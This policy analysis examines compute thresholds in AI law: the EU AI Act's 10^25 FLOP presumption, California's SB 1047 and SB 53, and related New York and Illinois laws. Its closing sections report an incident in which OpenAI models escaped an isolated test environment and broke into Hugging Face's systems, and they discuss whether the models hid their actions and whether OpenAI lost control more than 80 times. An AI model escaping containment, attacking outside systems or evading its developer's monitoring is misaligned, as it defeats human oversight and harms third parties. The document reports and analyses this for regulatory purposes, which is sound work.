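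Perplexity is also harder than compute to use in law. OpenAI measures it on its own private code, while Anthropic uses different data and different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A regulator would need a common test text that no company had trained on, and the companies that rent out chips could not check the result from their records. Because some text is inherently unpredictable, perplexity also has an unknown minimum. Pachocki expects small improvements near that minimum to bring larger leaps in ability, which would make it harder to choose a safe threshold in advance.

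The proposed use is also more demanding. Heim and Koessler wanted a filter, while Pachocki wants a number that would help decide when development must stop. A measure that ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of o3 could therefore lead to halting development of the wrong model. However, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

Kaplan would combine a capability index that includes the effects of later training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures would indicate danger far better than a FLOP count does, but they all require access to a company's models and records, so a regulator would still need an easier way to decide which companies to audit.

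## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU uses training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and the European Commission, its executive, makes the final decision. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how it interprets those rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

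The EU AI Act has two levels of rules for general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The model's provider, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model also poses systemic risk, and the provider has further duties.

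### How the presumption works

Article 51 of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, gives two grounds for classifying a model as one with systemic risk. The first is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under the first ground, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

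The presumption uses a fixed number, but the Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve. When GPT-4 became the first model known to pass 10^25 FLOP, in March 2023, using that much compute was strong evidence that a model was at the frontier, but it is much weaker evidence now. The Commission expected this change. In its Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it explained that a handful of companies were then developing models above the threshold, that training one cost tens of millions of euros, and that it might update the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models.

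Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, or to add benchmarks and other indicators, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission decides when a change is necessary. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

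Article 52 sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue, with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

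- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it
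- the number of registered end users

Compute is only one of the seven criteria for designation, and the last two concern a model's reach rather than how it was made. A modest model with millions of users could be designated for that reason.

### One model from estimate to duties

Suppose a company decides in late 2026 to train a model of the same size and ability as Llama 3.1 405B and to offer it in the EU. (Meta's own model was on the market before August 2025, and the Act gives providers of such models until August 2027 to comply.)

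The provider first estimates the model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates Llama's in two ways. The usual rule of thumb gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a longer calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. It also accepts a calculation from the number of chips, their running time, peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve.

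Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the chips together would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 68 days.

The Commission expects the company to estimate its total training compute before training starts and to notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold, so the company cannot wait until the eighteenth day. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A company whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP would have to keep monitoring its compute in case later training takes the model over the threshold.

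When it notifies the Commission, the company can argue that the presumption does not fit its model. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores as evidence, since there may be no model to test yet. This company has a good case on capability, because DeepSeek R1 had far outscored Llama in science and mathematics by January 2025, and a new model at Llama's level would be far behind the most advanced models of late 2026. But the company has to prove this with arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will also weigh how far the model exceeds the threshold, in this case nearly fourfold. The company cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that a capable model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks. It regards safeguards as the way a provider meets its duty to reduce those risks.

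Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the company must comply with the duties while it waits. If the Commission intends to refuse, it sends a draft decision and lets the company respond. If it accepts the arguments, the extra duties end the day it tells the company. The Commission can reverse its acceptance if the facts change or the company's information turns out to be wrong, and it can still designate the model later.

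If the company fails to rebut the presumption, it must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which deliberately looks for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack. Systemic risks include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. These duties apply even if the company releases the model under an open-source licence, and it must also produce the ordinary documentation from which open-source models are otherwise exempt.

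This procedure is a filter in the sense used earlier. The Commission cannot fine a provider merely for training a model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it can fine one that fails to notify or neglects the duties. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €50 million could face up to €15 million, or 30 per cent of its turnover.

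### What counts towards the total

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler would have left out. Operations count equally in every number format, so a provider that switches to a faster, less precise format does not lower its count.

The compute used to generate synthetic text for training counts too, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts compute used for testing the finished model, failed experiments, research that only added to the staff's knowledge, and training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. Compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation is also exempt.

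The exemption for parent models can determine whether a company must notify. Suppose a company owns the model from the first section, which has 400 billion parameters and took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and uses it to write a trillion tokens of private training text. At about two operations per parameter for each token, generating the text takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens that include this text, which takes another 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, so the company need not notify. If the parent's training counted, the total would be 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the company would have to notify.

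A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a company may distil dozens of small models from one large one, and most of them will be less capable than this parent model. If the provider markets the parent in the EU, the Commission will look at it anyway. But the exemption also applies when the parent belongs to someone else or never reaches the market, and then it is possible that nobody has examined the model the abilities came from.

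Erben and colleagues warned that such exemptions are hard to check. Records of chip use show how many operations a company performed but not what each was for. They recommended that providers report both an estimate based on hardware and one based on the model's size, so that a regulator could investigate any large gap between the two. The Commission lets providers choose one method.

The 30 per cent margin also makes the threshold less precise. A provider that honestly estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may actually have used up to 1.24 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. The margin matters mainly for models near the threshold, where compute was already a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

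### Modified models

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original is a model with systemic risk. Anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model this heavily takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

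The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such large changes. It admits that few modifications now reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Under the rule, many small firms that fine-tune a model for customer service or legal drafting avoid a provider's obligations.

But the one-third test relies on compute, which has proved least informative when a company modifies an existing model. If another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, it would have used far less than a third of V3's training compute and would not normally have become R1's provider. Removing a model's safeguards takes even less compute. The original provider remains responsible for anticipating such changes, which is a heavy demand on a company that has released its model for anyone to download. The test is only indicative,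 so the Commission could treat a smaller modification as significant if it learned of it.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI has compiled the most detailed public list. By June 2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. It counts each large training run once and leaves out versions fine-tuned from the same model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the figure as 33, from 12 developers, in October 2026. The true number must be higher by now, but there is no reliable later count.

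Even the estimates for the 33 models are uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of them as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative. When companies disclose nothing, it often infers compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals. Twelve of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so some of them may be below the threshold. The same imprecision makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to detect developers bunching just below the threshold, because they couldn't distinguish a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the duties from one that used 1.5 × 10^25.

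Forecasters expect the number of models above 10^25 FLOP to grow rapidly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, which is probably an underestimate because the underlying data are skewed towards well-known models. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the higher level of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues' predictions of the number above 10^25 for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

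These forecasts assume that developers keep using more compute for each model. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the projections for 10^26 may be too high. The disclosure gives less reason to doubt the projections for 10^25, since a model can use well under 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25 several times over.

The Act's definition is meant to catch only models that match the most advanced, which is easier to check than whether models above 10^25 FLOP are harmless. By late 2026, newer models have overtaken all 33 on Epoch AI's list, and a few of the 33, such as Aramco's Metabrain, were probably never among the best. Judged by today's frontier, the threshold is therefore almost entirely over-inclusive for models from before mid-2025. This has cost providers little so far, because nearly all of those models were on the market before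 August 2025, which gives them until August 2027 to comply. It will become expensive if providers must then run full risk assessments on models that nobody considers advanced.

It could also burden the regulator. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. That was roughly one person for each model on the 2025 list. If the unit does not grow, each person will have three to nine models to cover by the end of 2028.

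### Whether rebuttal and designation correct the errors

The Act lets providers rebut the presumption for models that the threshold wrongly covers, and it lets the Commission designate models that the threshold wrongly misses. The Commission has had the power to decide both since August 2025. No designation or successful rebuttal appears to have become public by December 2026, so it is unclear whether anyone has used either procedure. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets, but that list does not seem to have appeared. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many providers have notified the Commission or how many have contested the presumption.

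Providers have fairly weak reasons to attempt a rebuttal. They must comply while they wait for a decision, so a slow one saves them little. They also have to argue that their product is well behind its competitors, which few companies want on record just before a launch. Many large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, have signed a voluntary code of practice whose safety chapter describes how to meet the systemic-risk duties. A company that already follows that chapter for one model may find it simpler to do the same for the next than to attempt a rebuttal.

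Rebuttal also doesn't help providers as their models age. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons, and again every six months after that. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model went over the compute threshold. That provider makes its case when it notifies the Commission, while the model is new and most likely to be near the frontier. On this reading, a model that deserved its classification in 2026 could still have it in 2029, unless the provider withdraws the model or the Commission raises the threshold.

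Designation has a different weakness because the Commission must first learn about the model. Providers below 10^25 FLOP need not notify, so the Commission has to rely on public test results, complaints and its scientific panel. V3 and R1, at about a third of the threshold, would have been good candidates in early 2025, but the Commission could not yet designate models. A similar model today would become subject to the duties only when the Commission informed its provider of the decision, and if the provider had released it for download, copies would already be circulating.

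The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot reach some dangerous ones. Its guidelines exclude some specialised models even at 10^24 FLOP, such as one that only forecasts the weather. A model trained only to design molecules would probably be excluded for the same reason, however dangerous it was. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells. Ansari cites a legal analysis by Pistillo which concludes that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but how the duties would apply to internal use has yet to be worked out.

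The Commission could in principle designate every important model below the threshold and release every model above it that lags too far behind to matter. But it would then have to judge models one at a time, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name that set's recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their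 training data.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which the 30-odd companies, some of them Chinese, were answering questions about safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right. If it is, the largest enforcement action so far is unrelated to the 10^25 threshold, because the duty to publish a summary applies to all general-purpose models.

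On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests did not imply that any company had broken the law, and the Commission appears to have imposed no fines under these rules by early December. A company that ignores a request or answers misleadingly can face the same maximum fine as for other breaches. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order its provider to reduce the risks it poses, or have it withdrawn from the market.

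Detection is improving slowly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the scientific panel of 60 experts has held its first meeting, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues had recommended protected whistleblowing because a regulator otherwise has few ways to discover an undeclared training run. Cloud companies know who is using large numbers of chips, but it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand their records. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

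It is therefore too early to say how well the duties deter. The maximum fines are large enough to matter to any company. But in Becker's formula, deterrence also depends on the probability of being caught, and four months of letters provide almost no evidence about how likely that is.

### The advice to raise the threshold

The Commission has not changed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and does not appear to have proposed a delegated act to do so. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, also left the threshold unchanged.

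Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The study is part of a collection by outside experts that does not represent the view of either body. They recommended the change because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought the threshold should capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly, and that the Commission should review it twice a year. They also suggested a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run.

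The largest run on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the moving threshold would have been roughly 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. Eight of the 33 models on the list have no numerical estimate of compute and might fall on either side of a higher threshold.

| Threshold in mid-2025 | Models with an estimate at or above it | Models covered if all eight without an estimate also exceed it |
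|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (current law) | 25 | 33 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP (a tenth of the largest run) | 6 | 14 |
| 10^26 FLOP (the study's recommendation) | 2 | 10 |

The moving threshold comes closer to the experts' target of 10 to 20 models than the figure they recommended does. But if one company trained an enormous model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and no longer cover any competitor's model below that, including those that had reached the same ability with better algorithms.

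Anthropic's disclosure also counts against the recommendation of 10^26. Had the Commission followed it in 2025, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen outside the presumption, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission would have had to designate them one by one to cover them. It left the threshold at 10^25, which keeps such models within the rules but also covers many weaker ones.

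Other studies in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* looked for criteria that could work alongside compute. One proposes combining scores from varied benchmarks into a single measure of capability and comparing each model with the most advanced. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* would pair a capability trigger with tests for particular dangers, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. The Commission could add any of these to the rules by delegated act. A benchmark measure would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities much better than a FLOP count does, and it would let the Commission exempt old models without also exempting new ones that use little compute.

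## State laws at 10^26 FLOP and the incident they did not cover

California, New York and Illinois each regulate the developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that first appeared in a 2023 federal order. Only the legislature can change California's threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's by delegated act. The first bill California lawmakers passed on the subject and an early draft of the current law would both have let state officials revise the threshold every year.

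### The vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the computing would have cost more than $100 million at market rental prices. From January 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure by regulation and updated it each year. If the agency did nothing, the figure would have stayed at 10^26. The aim was to cover models that posed a significant risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause such harm, along with federal thresholds and the views of companies, academics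 and open-source developers. A new nine-member board would have had to approve each regulation.

The agency would have had less freedom than this suggests, because it could not change the $100 million cost test. Suppose a chip like Nvidia's H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations, and $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt, since its training would have cost only $42 million. The agency could have raised the threshold freely, but lowering it by much more than a quarter would have had no further effect. At $1 an hour, lowering it from 10^26 would have had no effect at all, because the cost test alone would have exempted every model below 1.44 × 10^26.

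A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer itself if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The agency could have revised that compute figure too.

SB 1047 required far more of developers than the present law does. Before training began, they had to protect the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The largest fines applied to violations that killed or injured someone, damaged property or imminently threatened public safety. The first such violation could cost a developer up to 10 per cent of the price of the model's training compute, and later ones up to 30 per cent, or $50 million and $150 million for a model with $500 million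 of training compute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SC Media's *Cybersecurity experts praise veto of California's AI safety bill* quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill targeted. He also thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Yearly revision by an agency would not have fixed this under-inclusion. Even without the cost test, a threshold low enough to cover a small model for designing molecules would also have covered thousands of harmless models.

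### How the second bill lost the power to revise

After the veto, Newsom set up the working group for which Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July 2025. The bill applied to "large developers", which at first meant anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation once a year.

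SB 1047 would have required its agency to issue regulations, while this draft allowed the Attorney General to issue them and apparently to replace compute with a different measure, where the agency could only have changed the numbers. The draft restricted this power to definitions that covered well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that small developers, or ones far behind the frontier, also posed a substantial risk of catastrophe, he had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. He could therefore have extended the definition to a rich company that trained frontier models with less than 10^26 operations, but not to a small company with a dangerous specialised model, which was the case that had worried Newsom.

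By September, lawmakers had replaced the Attorney General's power with a yearly report and recommendations to the legislature from the state's Department of Technology. A second analysis under the same title, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among the changes lawmakers made to narrow the bill and meet opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue test, which the committee had added in July to spare start-ups, from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and counted some kinds of safety incident only if they caused actual harm. The committee did not connect any of these changes with a particular opponent. Developers had an obvious reason to welcome a fixed threshold, because it is easier to plan around.

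| Version | Threshold | Who could change it | Maximum fine for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Government Operations Agency, by yearly regulation | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | 10^26 operations | Attorney General, by optional yearly regulation | Not yet specified (later $10 million) |
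| SB 53 as enacted | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | $1 million per violation |

### The two tests in force

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sets one test for compute and another for revenue. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained one or started to. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

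Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees who raise concerns.

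A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of such models.

Under these tests, a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties. The law provides no fine if it fails to report an incident, because the $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations has no duties under the law. The revenue test can exempt a developer from the heavier duties but cannot extend the law to one whose models are all below 10^26 operations, so it does much less than the spending test that Ball and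 Ramakrishnan proposed.

The duties to publish model reports and report incidents also apply only to individual models above the threshold. If McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training compute is right, California does not require the company to publish model reports for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

SB 53 has no separate threshold for companies that modify other developers' models. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to modify a downloadable model that took 1.5 × 10^26 to train. In the EU it would probably count as the provider of a new model, because it used more than a third of the original compute. It would also have passed SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning. Under SB 53 it appears not to be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute the company itself used or intends to use.

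A large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. These fines are act-based sanctions, because they do not require proof of harm, and only the Attorney General can seek them. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU Act's maximum for a provider of that size is about 3 per cent.

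Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure from large developers, so lawmakers could accept a cruder threshold than one that decided who had to undergo audits.

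### The yearly recommendation

The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It has to advise whether the law's three main definitions (of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large one) need changing so that they keep applying to the frontier and to well-resourced companies. The law lists what it must take into account:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, matching any federal definition that suits the law's purposes
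- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

Compute does better on the last three than perplexity and capability tests do. Revenue also does well on them, because it is easy to check and a company usually knows roughly what it earned last year.

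None of the listed factors concerns how dangerous the covered models are. SB 1047 would have required its agency to consider the compute used to train models judged likely to cause serious harm, whereas the department's task is to follow the frontier. If frontier developers move from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the department could recommend a threshold that exempts models trained with 2 × 10^26, even if those models are as dangerous as before.

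The California Department of Technology committed to reviewing only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. The intrusion into Hugging Face became public more than six weeks after that deadline, and McCandlish made his disclosure six months after it. The department can still consider both, since the law requires it to assess recent developments, but nobody could address them in the official consultation. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed nothing filed under the department's entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department does not appear to have published any recommendations since.

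The legislature does not have to act on the department's recommendations. Under SB 1047 or the July draft, by contrast, a new threshold could have applied from January 2027 without another vote. Both kept 10^26 until then, so removing the power to revise the threshold without a vote did not change which models California covered in 2026.

### New York and Illinois

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores, as building on California's law. New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts New York's limit at 72 hours, the same limit SB 1047 would have set. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, written by Daniel Didech. It was the first state law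 to require outside safety auditors, a requirement California had removed from its own bill.

A legal analysis by Arnold and Llerena (2026), *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that the three states' laws define a critical safety incident identically. A developer therefore has to report the same incidents in each state, and any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

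The analysis also recommends giving agencies narrow powers to refine incident reporting by regulation, which suggests that existing powers fall short. California's Office of Emergency Services has one such power, but can use it only to let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. A power over incident reports would not extend to the compute threshold, so a regulator might be able to ask covered developers for more information but not bring other developers under the law.

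### Why OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

SB 53 required a report only if the models were frontier models, trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the event was a critical safety incident. Public accounts disagree about which condition was not met.

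The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is accessing a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, or altering or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The intrusion resembled the conduct covered by this second category, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, but the harm was far below those thresholds.

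A loss of control over a frontier model also counts if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have been hurt. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would also have counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". Under that wording, the state could have argued that Hugging Face's losses qualified.

The remaining category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading is closer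 to the text. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and a test of hacking is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer.

Arnold and Llerena still doubted that the incident qualified. It was unclear from what OpenAI had published whether the models had hidden their actions or had just used every available means to complete their task. They thought an increased risk of catastrophe would be the hardest element to prove, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

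The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). "Threshold" could refer to training compute or to the seriousness of the incident, but Governor Newsom's response suggests seriousness. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen the list of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, which would be an odd remedy if the only problem had been the models' training compute.

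The other explanation has some support. McCandlish cited the Hugging Face incident when he warned against relying on 10^26 alone, which implies that compute was part of the reason the laws did not cover it. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of either model. A company's most capable unreleased model could well exceed 10^26 operations, although Anthropic's disclosure shows that outsiders can badly overestimate such figures. Having trained some other model above the threshold would not by itself subject OpenAI to the duty, which applies only to incidents involving the developer's frontier models.

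The law's narrow definition of an incident is enough to explain why OpenAI had no clear duty to report, and lowering California's threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not alone have changed that. The compute threshold may or may not have been a second obstacle. If the law had required reports of every serious loss of control but kept the 10^26 threshold, whether OpenAI had to report would have depended on figures that only OpenAI has.

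In 2025, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to revise who counted as a large developer. That power would not have closed this gap even if it had taken effect earlier, because it did not extend to what counted as an incident. The Department of Technology's review has the same limit, since "critical safety incident" is not among the three definitions it must examine.

SB 1047 would have come much closer to requiring a report. Its definition of an incident required no injury, and it included a critical failure of technical controls and a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The developer would have had 72 hours to report. But the state would still have had to show that the event increased the risk of critical harm and that the models met both the compute and cost thresholds. Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September, Pho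 reported, he was arguing that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

A report under SB 53 would have given the public little information anyway. It only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services receives these reports confidentially and will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. OpenAI's voluntary statement gave the public more information than that. KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures. The other developers' models may have stayed contained, or the companies may not have disclosed their failures.

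### A suit that does not depend on compute

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, neither of which mentions AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people.

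Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. He says the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its AI agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give full details. He called the Hugging Face incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

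Neither claim depends on how many operations were used to train the models. Bonta could have brought the same two claims against a small company that let a model trained with 10^24 operations attack others. But he has to prove what OpenAI did, what it told people and whom it harmed or endangered, which is harder than checking whether a model's training exceeded 10^26 operations. Other states have also looked to general law. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that in August a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy statutes.

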